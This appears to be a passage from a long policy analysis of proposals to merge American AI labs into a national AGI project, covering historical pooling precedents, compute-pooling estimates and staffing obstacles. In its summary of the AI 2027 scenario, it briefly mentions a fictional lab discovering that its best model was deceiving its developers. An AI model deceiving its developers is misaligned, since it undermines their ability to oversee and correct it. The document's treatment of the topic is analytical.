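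SCSP did offer some evidence that China wanted AGI. It named two Chinese institutes that openly aimed to build it, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and pointed out that the United States had no national program with AGI in its name. But SCSP gave no budget or chip count for either institute, and it described the second as emphasizing cognitive science and neuroscience, a fairly different approach from that of the leading labs. It also cited the 2017 plan that Lovely had read as industrial policy.

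### What happened to the recommendation

Congress hasn't created the program. It was busy with a budget bill when Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios. The 2026 defense authorization act mentions AGI, but only to require the Pentagon to form a committee to study where the technology is heading and what the Pentagon's policy should be. Congress has sometimes done what the commission recommended, though. The commission's second recommendation in 2024 was to end duty-free entry for packages worth less than $800, and Congress voted in 2025 to repeal that exemption.

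By September 2026, the main argument in Washington was about whether to slow AI down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising to develop AI more slowly, and suspended work on training its strongest models. The same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Congress had therefore not passed legislation either to race for AGI or to slow AI down. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026), written in October, says that Congress and the President were far from agreeing on the government's role, and proposes a new commission to work it out.

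The existing commission also seems to have dropped the idea. In 2025 it highlighted ten of its 28 recommendations, and none of the nine it published in full was for an AGI program. The tenth, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified, so it may include one. On AI, the commission focused on export controls. It wanted Chinese customers to rent the most advanced chips through the cloud, under supervision, instead of buying them.

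The US-China commission (USCC) released its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) on November 18, with chapters on China's use of data and its bid to control every layer of AI technology. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) describes AI proposals about Chinese models, chips and data, but none for an AGI program. The commission wants independent security reviews before Americans use Chinese open-weight models for sensitive purposes. It also wants exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China won't use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. Like the DX rating, this requirement would give American buyers priority for scarce chips.

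Kuiken, now the vice chair, has a new priority too. In August 2026 he told Reuters that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy, according to *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网. He was discussing a new commission report on how China collects data from its factories and other businesses, which can't be scraped from the internet. If China's advantage lies in that data, merging the American labs would do little to counter it. A merger would pool chips and researchers for training frontier models, where the commission had already judged the United States to be ahead.

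## Which past national projects are good precedents?

Aschenbrenner and the US-China commission both took the Manhattan Project as their model, but that project created a new industry rather than merging rival companies. A merger of the AI labs would be closer to a few less famous cases in which competing American companies pooled things they owned, usually because the government pushed them to.

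### How the Manhattan Project worked

The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942 and a month later put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the Pentagon's construction, in charge of the whole bomb program. President Roosevelt approved full-scale plants that December, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over after the war. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, compared with an early estimate of $148 million. At its peak the project took 1% of federal spending, or the 0.4% of GDP that Levin and Maas cited. The Congressional Research Service report dates the peak to 1946, but Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* dates it to 1944, which fits the construction schedule better.

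Groves had a great deal of power for one officer. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official Department of Energy history, describes how Groves moved within two days to buy a site in Tennessee that his cautious predecessor had wanted to study further. A small committee above him set policy, but he knew he would have money as long as the White House backed him. Congress hardly supervised him, and in February 1944 its leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check.

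Private companies did most of the building for the Manhattan Project. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Stone & Webster built a plant to separate uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs. Tennessee Eastman ran the plant, and Westinghouse and General Electric supplied equipment. DuPont's managers doubted that plutonium, the other possible fuel, could be mass-produced by 1945, but they took on the work after General Groves, the project's director, appealed to their patriotism. Each company had its own job, and none had a competing bomb program to give up. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak and made more than 600,000 hires in all, according to The Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013). Most built or ran factories.

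In May 1942 nobody could tell which way of making bomb fuel would work, so the scientists in charge recommended pursuing four at once, three that separated uranium and one that made plutonium in a reactor. In November the project dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept breaking, and went straight to full-scale plants for the other three. This plan nearly failed because the magnets shorted out at one uranium plant and the other still lacked a usable barrier, the porous metal sheet its method depended on.

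Some of the help came from outside the project. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb program, but the physicist Philip Abelson kept working for the Navy on a fifth method, thermal diffusion. The project's scientific leaders had judged this method too slow. In April 1944 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the weapon-design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, told Groves about Abelson's work. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 21 times as many columns as Abelson's, to supply slightly enriched uranium to the struggling plants at Oak Ridge.

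Because the Manhattan Project had a single commander, it could back several methods of enriching uranium and combine them when each fell short, which rival companies probably wouldn't have done. But it also gave up on the centrifuge, which later became the standard method, and it was lucky that someone outside the project had kept working on another method it had rejected.

Secrecy was strict enough that many workers learned what they had been making from radio reports about Hiroshima. Gosling thinks secrecy helped Groves by letting him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. But at least four Soviet spies worked at Los Alamos. *Betrayal, treason, lies, and spies* (Gibson, 2025) names them as Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer. Seborer's role became public only in 2019. The project's internal history, written in 1944, had said that investigators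 prevented any substantial leak (Aftergood, 2014). In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested a bomb similar to the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Aschenbrenner's secure site would presumably be harder to steal from than a startup's office, but even Groves's guards and censors didn't stop people who had clearance and sympathized with the Soviet Union.

The race against Germany was also partly imaginary. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided not to attempt a crash program in June 1942, three months before Groves took command. The Allies didn't learn this until 1944, and they carried on anyway. Lovely feared roughly the same thing about China, but the Americans in 1942 were at war with Germany and had much better reasons to assume the worst.

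### Nobody was selling atomic bombs

The biggest difference from today is that in 1942 no private companies were building and selling the bomb, and its only possible customer was the government. Much of the early research came from university teams at Columbia, Berkeley, Chicago and elsewhere. These teams competed for the project's backing, but they had no shareholders, and Groves could end the University of Virginia's centrifuge work without ruining anyone's business. Ending Claude or GPT to leave one model lineage would be a very different decision, because companies already sell these models.

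The historian Adam Tooze makes a financial version of this objection in his October 2026 essay *Against historic normalization*. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Tooze thinks today's AI race is driven by private greed and risky debt, and that the comparison with 1942 hides this. He is criticizing the race, not a merger, but his point also applies to a merger because investors have paid for the labs' future profits. A government that took over the labs' main work would have to pay those investors or fight them.

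The Manhattan Project also had a clear end point. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, whereas AI gives an advantage by degrees. Groves could say he had finished in July 1945, when a test bomb exploded in the desert. A merged AI lab might always have a better model to train, so the government would have no obvious moment to let the companies separate. The merged lab would also have less of a monopoly than Groves had, because AI development is spread across the private sector, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) notes.

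Some people want to copy only part of the Manhattan Project. In *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, Major General Jake Kwon and Benjamin Jensen point out that the Army built and guarded the places where the scientists worked. They want it to do something similar for AI. Reserve and National Guard engineers would help for short periods with data centers and power plants, and teams of counterintelligence and cyber specialists would help companies protect their sites from spies. Kwon and Jensen also want the Army to train people for this work and to adopt AI quickly itself.

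Supporters of a "Second Manhattan Project" would leave the labs separate because they accept that AI now depends more on a large network of firms than on secluded scientists. An Army general isn't a neutral judge of whether the Army is needed. The security half of the proposal is more convincing, since companies can hire construction workers themselves but can't set up a counterintelligence service.

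Rebecca Gibbons (2026) thinks nuclear comparisons have misdirected AI policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, she quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She argues that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the analogy: who commands the technology, how the two fields approach safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She wants to give the US government more time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, so she considers comparisons that encourage haste harmful.

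Gibbons does find one part of the analogy useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide more or less alone to release a model that might help someone hurt millions of people. The harm from a model comes later, through misuse, but in both cases a great deal depends on one person's judgment. This concern doesn't by itself favor a merger, which would cut the number of people making these decisions from about five to one. Whether that was an improvement would depend on who could overrule that person.

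### Three times that rivals pooled

| Case | What the rivals pooled | Who was in command | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads, 1917–20 | Track, terminals, locomotives and cars | A federal director general | The owners got their railroads back after 26 months |
| RCA, from 1919 | Radio patents | General Electric at first, with an admiral attending board meetings | An antitrust settlement in 1932 separated the owners |
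| SEMATECH, from 1987 | Money, engineers and research on manufacturing | Its member companies, with the Pentagon paying about half | The members gave up federal money in 1996 and let in foreign companies |

The railroads are the closest precedent for a forced merger of a whole industry. In 1917, some 2,900 companies owned or controlled nearly 400,000 miles of track. When the United States entered the First World War, loaded freight cars piled up at the eastern ports while shippers elsewhere had no empty ones. The companies first tried to coordinate voluntarily through their own board. Martorelli, in *When the Government Took Over the Railroads* (Financial History, 2024), reports that this worked for a few months and then failed, with the number of stuck loaded cars rising from 60,000 in July to more than 180,000 by early November. Shippers had made the shortage worse by hoarding empty cars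 in case they couldn't get more.

In December 1917 President Wilson used a wartime law to take control of the railroads. The government rented them, as Burns puts it in *United States Railroad Administration (USRA)*, rather than buying them, and paid each company its average operating income for the three years up to June 1917. Wilson made the Treasury secretary, William McAdoo, director general. McAdoo divided the country into seven regions and put railroad executives in charge of them. He made those executives give up their company posts, on the principle that "no man can serve two masters", as he explained nine months later in *Report to the President* (McAdoo 1918).

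Once the railroads had nothing to gain from competing, some improvements were easy. McAdoo's managers ran two companies' single tracks as one double track, sent freight by the fastest route, and stopped charging one railroad for using another's cars. They replaced 564 ticket offices with 101 shared ones. They let a shipment start only if someone at the destination could unload it. By November 1918, a shortage of 148,000 cars had become a small surplus. McAdoo was reporting on his own agency, and some of the jam would have cleared anyway because he took over during an unusually severe winter. But voluntary pooling had failed the autumn before he took over, and pooling under one command clearly did better. Customers paid for part of this through freight rates, which rose by 25% on average.

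Support for federal control disappeared soon after the fighting stopped. McAdoo asked for five more years of it, but Congress returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920. It guaranteed their profits for six months and agreed to pay them more than $530 million, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*. In *Financial History*, Martorelli calls the experiment reasonably successful, but the government did not repeat it in the Second World War.

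Two things made Wilson's 26-month takeover of the railroads tolerable for their owners, and neither would carry over easily to AI. First, Wilson could base the rent on past profits. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly lost money, so the same formula would give their investors little or nothing. Second, the railroads still had their track and customers when the owners got them back in 1920. A lab that stopped training its own models for that long would come back with a badly outdated one, so its owners would be right to treat a temporary merger as permanent.

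RCA, the Radio Corporation of America, began with a patent deadlock. The best radio tube of the time combined two inventions. The Marconi company held the patent on one and AT&T on the other, so neither could legally sell the tube without the other's permission. During World War I the Navy told manufacturers to use whatever inventions they needed and promised to cover any patent claims, but the deadlock returned after the war. In 1919 General Electric was about to sell powerful long-distance transmitters to the British-controlled Marconi company, and Navy officers persuaded it not to. General Electric instead bought out Marconi's American subsidiary and turned it into RCA.

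By 1921 AT&T, Westinghouse and the United Fruit Company, which used radio to manage its banana ships, had joined. The members had roughly 2,000 patents between them and divided up the business. General Electric and Westinghouse made receivers, RCA sold them, and AT&T kept radio telephony. American companies no longer depended on a British one for radio across the Atlantic, as the Navy had wanted.

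The pool's members had made these agreements before anyone understood that the main use of radio would be broadcasting to the public. They disputed who owned the new business until AT&T sold its stations to RCA in 1926. Other manufacturers complained about having to pay RCA for licenses, the Justice Department sued in 1930, and in 1932 General Electric and Westinghouse agreed to give up their shares in RCA. The pool broke the deadlock, but the government spent years undoing the cartel it had helped to create. The AI labs have nothing much like that deadlock, since each can already build a frontier model without its rivals' permission.

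In 1987, 14 American companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, formed SEMATECH, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. They feared competition from Japanese chipmakers, which had overtaken American ones in world sales. The Pentagon contributed about $100 million a year, and the members matched that amount and lent engineers. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, became its first chief executive.

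SEMATECH's original plan was for its members to develop better ways of making chips together in a shared factory. But the members were unwilling to share their best manufacturing methods, because those methods were a large part of what they competed on. SEMATECH soon shifted its attention to the companies that supplied their chipmaking machines, since better machines would benefit every member. Even that didn't always work. GCA, which made machines that print circuits onto silicon, received a lot of SEMATECH money and still closed in 1993 because too few chipmakers bought its products.

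American chipmakers regained the lead in the early 1990s, but nobody has shown how much SEMATECH contributed. A trade agreement with Japan, Korean competition in memory chips and Intel's success with processors all helped. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that SEMATECH membership led companies to cut their own research spending by a total of about $300 million a year, which suggests they were duplicating less work. That is a respectable result, but the companies kept designing, making and selling rival chips throughout.

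### Apollo and Warp Speed

People who dislike the Manhattan Project as a model often suggest Apollo instead. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, accept that the country might need a huge AGI program but want it to be public and run by civilians. Martell writes as a former defense insider, having been the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer.

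They expect the country that uses AI most widely to gain most from it, and they think people won't use what they don't trust. Their example is nuclear power. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, but people still associate it with the bomb. They warn that a secret military AGI project could make people distrust AI in the same way. They would spend the money on things like education, safety research, power plants, public uses such as health care, and technical approaches that the companies are neglecting.

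This is a sensible list, but the program it describes isn't much like Apollo. NASA had one goal and was its own only customer, and like Groves it hired companies that weren't already selling the product. The Congressional Research Service compared Apollo and the Manhattan Project with federal energy research since the 1970s, which cost $118 billion over 35 years and is generally regarded as less successful. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its results had to sell in a market. Chessen and Martell's program would have the same two difficulties. Lilian Coral, in *A Historical Model for AI Regulation and Collaboration*, prefers the Human Genome Project as a model. That project did have a private competitor, Celera, and the two announced their draft genomes together in 2000 without merging.

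Operation Warp Speed is a better match for an industry with several strong companies. In 2020 officials backed six Covid vaccines based on three technologies, and paid for manufacturing before they knew which ones would work. Pfizer took no federal development money, but it had an advance order worth almost $2 billion. Regulators authorized its vaccine and Moderna's in December 2020, seven months after the program began. Two of the six never reached American patients. A scientist and a general led the program, but they did not run the companies, which kept their own research and products.

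*We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), a Washington Examiner article by the AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye, proposes that the government agree with the labs on definitions and tests, pay for a few ambitious projects, help coordinate computing power, and protect the labs from foreign spies. This would meet the security argument for a national project without merging the labs. It would not address the worry that rival labs won't dare to slow down, and it might make that problem worse, because paying several labs to go faster would give each of them another reason to race. Hurrying was less risky for vaccine makers, who could mostly harm only their own trial results, which regulators checked before the public got a dose.

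### When has pooling worked?

Pooling has worked best for things that are scarce and interchangeable. Any American railroad could use another's freight cars, and a radio maker could use any patent once it had a license. Pooling has worked worst for whatever the companies compete on. SEMATECH's members, for example, kept their best methods to themselves. If AI labs behave the same way, they might agree to share chips, security and perhaps safety research, but they would resist sharing their algorithmic secrets. The government could order them to, as Wilson ordered the railroads, but it would be harder to verify that researchers had explained everything they know than that railroads had shared their freight cars.

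The railroads also ran a service that everyone already understood, so McAdoo had to move more freight with the same cars rather than invent something. Where the technology was still changing, as with bomb fuel and radio, the people in charge badly misjudged which parts would matter. More recently, the rocket companies that formed United Launch Alliance had almost all of the Pentagon's large launches to themselves until SpaceX, which had stayed outside, won the right to compete in 2015 and then overtook them. A single AI project would be safer from this kind of mistake if a capable competitor remained outside it, but then the merger would be incomplete.

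None of these cases replaced several leading companies' main products with one shared product, so none is a real precedent for ending all but one model lineage. The cases are also few and varied. Neither the radio companies nor the chipmakers pooled their resources under the pressure of a war. The railroads did, but Wilson did not take them over until eight months after the US entered the First World War, when voluntary coordination had publicly failed and a regulator had told Congress that it could never work.

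## How would the labs' compute be pooled, and how much time would it save?

Chips are the AI resource most like the freight cars of 1917. They are scarce, most labs could make some use of a rival's, and a single authority could assign them wherever they would be most useful. If a merger sped anything up in its first year, it would probably do so by pooling compute. The time saved would depend on how many chips the project could use for one job and how soon the largest lab would have had that many anyway.

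### Where the chips are

By the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s, and perhaps 16 million of those were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Google owned about a quarter of the world's total and Meta about a tenth, but many of their chips weren't used for AGI work. About half of Google's AI computing goes to its cloud business, and Google DeepMind shares the other half with uses such as recommendation systems. Meta needs many chips to choose the posts and ads on Instagram. OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's running compute.

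Epoch AI's central estimates for the five leading labs add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, 3.5 times what OpenAI, the largest user, had. All five have grown since. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity and Anthropic with perhaps 1.4, and outside forecasters expected each to have 5 or 6 by the end of 2026. The ratio may have changed much less. If OpenAI quadrupled its compute in 2026, Anthropic caught up with it, and the other three labs tripled theirs, the five together would have 3.4 times as much as OpenAI.

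The labs have also begun to rent compute from one another. In spring 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Google also rents compute from SpaceX. Renting can move chips from a trailing lab to a leading one, as the head of a merged project would, so a merger adds less as these deals become more common.

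Research and training took more than half of Anthropic's compute budget in 2025 and about half of OpenAI's compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). The training run that produces a finished model takes only a minority of the research share. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the labs use the rest to run experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models they never release.

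A finer breakdown involves a lot of guesswork. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean's (2025) best guess for a leading lab's compute use in 2025 was 40% for training runs, 30% for customers, 20% for generating training data and 5% for experiments, with small amounts for monitoring and for AI that helps with research. Epoch AI's work on OpenAI in 2024 suggests his figure for experiments is too low.

### Obstacles to using them as one machine

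The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is a quarter of what the five labs were using a year ago, so a training run on all their chips would have to span many sites. During training, the chips must keep combining their updates into one set of weights, and slow links between sites leave expensive chips idle. In April 2025 Dean doubted that OpenAI's chips, which came from three cloud companies, were connected well enough for a run much larger than one site could handle. But Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters and that Google did the same with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Distance therefore looks like an engineering problem that the labs already know how to handle, at least between sites that one developer has set up for the purpose.

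The differences between the labs' chips are a harder problem. OpenAI uses mostly Nvidia chips and Google mostly its own TPUs. About half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 was Amazon's Trainium2, and the rest was Nvidia chips and TPUs. Engineers have to rewrite and retune training software to move it from one kind of chip to another. Anthropic already works with three kinds, but splitting a single training run among them is harder, because the chips work in step and the slowest ones hold up the others. If the project had limited its largest run at the end of 2025 to the three labs that rely mainly on Nvidia (OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI), it would have had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents, less than twice what OpenAI had alone. The other chips could still have run experiments and served customers.

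OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts, and a project that absorbed the lab would take over the payments. To pay less, the project would have to force Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle to accept a loss, which would raise legal as well as technical questions.

The project would also have to decide what to do about customers. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year and supply only three- or fourfold, so every chip taken away from customers is costly. The Carnegie Endowment paper *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that opening a 100-megawatt American data center a year late costs its owner more than $500 million over the center's lifetime. At that rate, leaving OpenAI's and Anthropic's end-of-2025 capacity unused for three months would cost about $4 billion, although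 an idle data center isn't quite the same as a late one. That figure doesn't include the loss from customers who would leave permanently.

If the labs stopped serving customers, they would free a lot of chips, perhaps doubling the number available for research. But OpenAI could do that now without a merger.

### How many months?

A simple calculation gives a first estimate of the time saved. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year. After t years, a run is gᵗ times as large as it is now. If pooling makes a run k times as large at once, the project has jumped to the point where gᵗ = k, so the number of years gained is:

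t = ln(k) / ln(g)

If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, merging five equal labs (k = 5) gains about 13 months, and a merger that multiplies the leader's compute by only 2.5 gains about 7. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, now puts growth at 5-fold a year. At that rate, merging the real labs, which would multiply the leader's compute by 3.5 (k = 3.5), gains a little over 9 months. The gain would be 11 months if growth were 4-fold a year and 8 months if it were 6-fold.

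Because the time saved grows with the logarithm of compute, adding more chips soon stops helping much. Suppose American companies hold 70% of the world's AI compute and the government took all of it, including the chips that run Instagram and cloud customers' software. Based on end-of-2025 figures, the project would have had about 11 million H100-equivalents, nearly twice the five labs' total. The time saved would have risen only from 9 months to 14.

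The gain also depends on which lab's models the project starts from. If it built on Anthropic's models, which led in October 2026, the pooled compute would be compared with Anthropic's smaller stock of chips. On the end-of-2025 figures, k would then be about 5 and the gain would be a year.

Pooling would save more time if growth in training compute slowed, because the largest lab would then take longer to catch up with the pool. Epoch AI attributes about a third of that growth to longer training runs, and expects this contribution to end once runs last about a year, perhaps around 2029. Growth would then slow to about threefold a year, and the same merger would save 14 months.

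These figures don't subtract the time the project would lose while it moved staff, rewrote software and renegotiated leases. A sudden increase in compute is also probably worth less than the same increase spread over a year, because a lab that grows gradually has time to learn from one experiment before it designs the next, whereas a merged lab would have to run many more experiments side by side. One way to allow for this is to count a sudden k-fold increase as only k to the power λ, where λ lies between 0 and 1. The time gained is then λ × ln(k) / ln(g), minus the delay caused by the merger. There is no good measurement of λ for a merged lab, so the values below are only illustrations.

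| Progress lost in the transition | Months gained if λ = 1 | If λ = 0.75 | If λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 months | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 6 months | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 12 months | −3 | −5 | −7 |

Losing three months of progress could mean three months at a standstill or six months at half speed. Aschenbrenner thought a merged lab would need a couple of years to function properly. Two years at three-quarters speed would lose six months of progress, which would cancel most or all of the time saved by pooling compute. The hardware work could go faster, since xAI built the first Colossus cluster in just over four months. Getting five sets of researchers to work as one team would probably take longer.

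Some factors could increase the time saved. Rival labs presumably run many of the same experiments, and a merged lab could stop repeating them. Compute may also matter more as AI takes over the research itself. In the scenario *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of a model think about 50 times as fast as people, yet they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because they lack the compute to test all their ideas. Extra chips would then be extremely useful, and there would be fewer human teams to merge. But if the labs merged in 2027 while people still largely ran them, a gain of zero to six months seems more likely than a year.

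### How large a run could a national project manage?

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) makes a more ambitious estimate by adding government-scale investment to the pooling. It considers a project, started by the US government, that consolidates private companies' compute and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or Apollo did at its peak. It concludes that the project could carry out a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about two years ahead of the trend. That is about 10,000 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4, and about 500 times the largest run known when Berg and Ho wrote.

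Berg and Ho reached this estimate in two ways. First, they assumed that the project would spend the same share of GDP as Apollo, 0.8% or $244 billion a year, for three years, with 80% going on hardware that performs 30% more operations per dollar each year. If the chips ran for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed, they would perform 1.2×10²⁹ operations. Second, they extrapolated Nvidia's sales to American buyers, which gave 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, enough for a run of about 3×10²⁹ operations.

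Those chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho didn't think electricity would stop the project. Power companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired generation in 2027, and the government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first.

The estimate is best read as an upper bound. A run on all 27 million H100-equivalents would leave none for customers or experiments for 100 days. Berg and Ho also point out that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that buying so many chips would raise prices. Before a lab attempts a run hundreds of times larger than its last one, it also needs trial runs at intermediate sizes to find out what breaks, and those take time however much hardware is available. GPT-4.5 took longer and needed much more human effort than OpenAI expected, perhaps partly for this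 reason.

Berg and Ho estimated separately that pooling without extra money or power would multiply the largest project's compute by 4 or 5 and bring progress forward by about a year, which matches the formula. The 9-month estimate is lower mainly because OpenAI's share of the five labs' compute turned out to be larger than a multiple of 4 or 5 implies.

The hardware has arrived sooner than Berg and Ho assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. If American companies still hold around 70% of it, they probably have more than 27 million H100-equivalents already, although the comparison is inexact because Berg and Ho counted only Nvidia chips. Private companies have invested in this hardware without a national project, but they haven't pooled it.

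### The consolidation in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in 2025, contains the most detailed account of how the labs' compute might be pooled. Its leading American lab, the fictional OpenBrain, uses 20% of the world's AI compute, while its Chinese rival, DeepCent, has 10%. In August 2027 the White House draws up a contingency plan to take the trailing American companies' data centers and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%.

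In one of the scenario's two endings, the President carries out a version of this plan that November. OpenBrain has discovered that its best model was deceiving its developers, and has replaced it with a safer one that speeds up research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. DeepCent is catching up. The President persuades the heads of the five trailing companies to give up their AGI projects and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. In return, they and many of their staff join the merged lab. American companies have 70% of the world's compute, but 20 percentage points of that stay outside the merged lab because the chips sit in small clusters, are used for critical work, or would be too hard to secure.

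In AI 2027, OpenBrain's share of compute rises from 20% to 50%, so k = 2.5, which is worth about 7 months at today's growth rate. OpenBrain gains nearly all of that time because the transfer takes effect within weeks. AI 2027 explains in a note that this depends on the other companies' leaders accepting token payments for their chips and not suing. Real shareholders and cloud companies would probably be less generous. However, OpenBrain's AI systems already do most of its research, so it can put the chips to use more quickly than a lab of newly merged human teams could.

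OpenBrain uses the time saved to make up for the slower, safer model. This is the best argument for pooling compute, since a lab with a lead can discard a dangerous system without falling behind. The argument holds only if the people in charge choose to use the lead that way, and if China doesn't respond by speeding up or going to war, which its leaders consider in the scenario.

The writers call the ending a forecast and say they don't endorse many of the choices in it. Their group has since moved further from consolidation. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, partly by spreading power across more companies and countries.

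### Is money still a reason?

Spending on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $130 billion a year in today's economy. Private investment in AI is already well above that. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected investment in AI data centers to exceed $300 billion by the end of the year, or about 1% of US GDP. In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that the biggest American technology companies would spend about $670 billion on compute clusters that year, or about 2% of GDP.

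The companies' spending, as a share of GDP, is about five times the Manhattan Project's. If the government added another 0.4% of GDP, it would increase that spending by only a fifth.

Even Aschenbrenner's much larger estimate, about a trillion dollars a year for AGI compute, no longer looks like a sum only a state could pay. In early 2025 The New Atlantis judged that the US was clearly not on course to spend that much, but by May 2026 Epoch AI expected worldwide AI investment to approach that rate within the year.

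Money could again become a reason to merge the labs if private investors pulled back. Investment in AI now takes most of the big cloud companies' operating profits, and they may not be able or willing to keep increasing their spending. Even if they are, the leading labs have been expanding their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and in a few years there will be little left to take. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling compute each year would then require investment to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. A government could find $2 trillion for one year in an emergency, but it couldn't keep doubling that sum unless AI was already making the economy grow much faster.

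For now, the companies need the government's help with permits, power and security more than they need its money. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that it would be worth paying at least double the usual price for electricity to open one a year sooner. Faster permits and grid connections would therefore help more than a modest subsidy. OpenAI has also argued, in a letter about strategic compute, that defending the country against AI-assisted hacking will take secure compute as well as the best models. The government could provide all of this help while leaving the five labs separate.

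## How would researchers, research secrets and model weights be combined?

Whoever controls a data center can use its chips and combine them with others into a bigger cluster. Researchers, however, can resign, and combining two sets of model weights doesn't produce a better model in the same way.

### Vetting, resignations and shares

Aschenbrenner expects a core team of a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. Most of the labs are in or near San Francisco, but Google DeepMind is based in London, so some of the team would have to move to another country. Anyone who handled classified information would also need a security clearance. That often takes months, and the government doesn't normally clear people who aren't American citizens.

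Nationality rules can be disruptive, as Anthropic found in June 2026. The Commerce Department used export controls to bar the company from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Fortune, 2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably verify users' nationality in real time, so it turned the models off for everyone. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* says that, by some accounts, the company even had to stop using them internally. The government lifted the order after weeks of negotiation, according to GovConWire.

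A merged project with the same rule would lose its foreign employees' work while the rule lasted. It could make exceptions, as the Manhattan Project did. Enrico Fermi was an Italian citizen when he built the first nuclear reactor in December 1942, while Italy was at war with the United States. Nationality was also a poor guide to loyalty, since three of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos were American by birth.

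Researchers who passed the vetting could still leave. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* (2026), jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier lab, points out that California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements and that a surprising number of core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. jhallard imagines the government forcing Anthropic to train a version of Claude that no longer refuses certain military requests. Three or four important people leave within a month, and each departure means a reorganization. The others stop working late, and the new model takes twice as long as usual. Investors get nervous, the staff's shares lose value, more people leave, and the lab the government now controls falls behind the frontier.

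jhallard's scenario is plausible for one lab under pressure while its rivals carry on as normal. But after a complete merger, a researcher who quit would have no American rival to join. The alternatives would be retirement, a startup without enough chips, or a job abroad, which the government might try to prevent. Fewer people would probably leave as a result, though nobody could make those who stayed work 80 hours a week.

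Much of the staff's pay at OpenAI and Anthropic is in shares, whose value depends on future profits that a merger might eliminate. If the government paid a good price for the shares, many researchers could afford to retire just when it needed them. If it paid too little, they would have a grievance. The obvious compromise is to spread the payment over several years and pay only those who stay. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a national project too dangerous to pursue, but they list other things that might persuade a company to join one, such as patriotism, help with security, more compute and data, and less bureaucracy.

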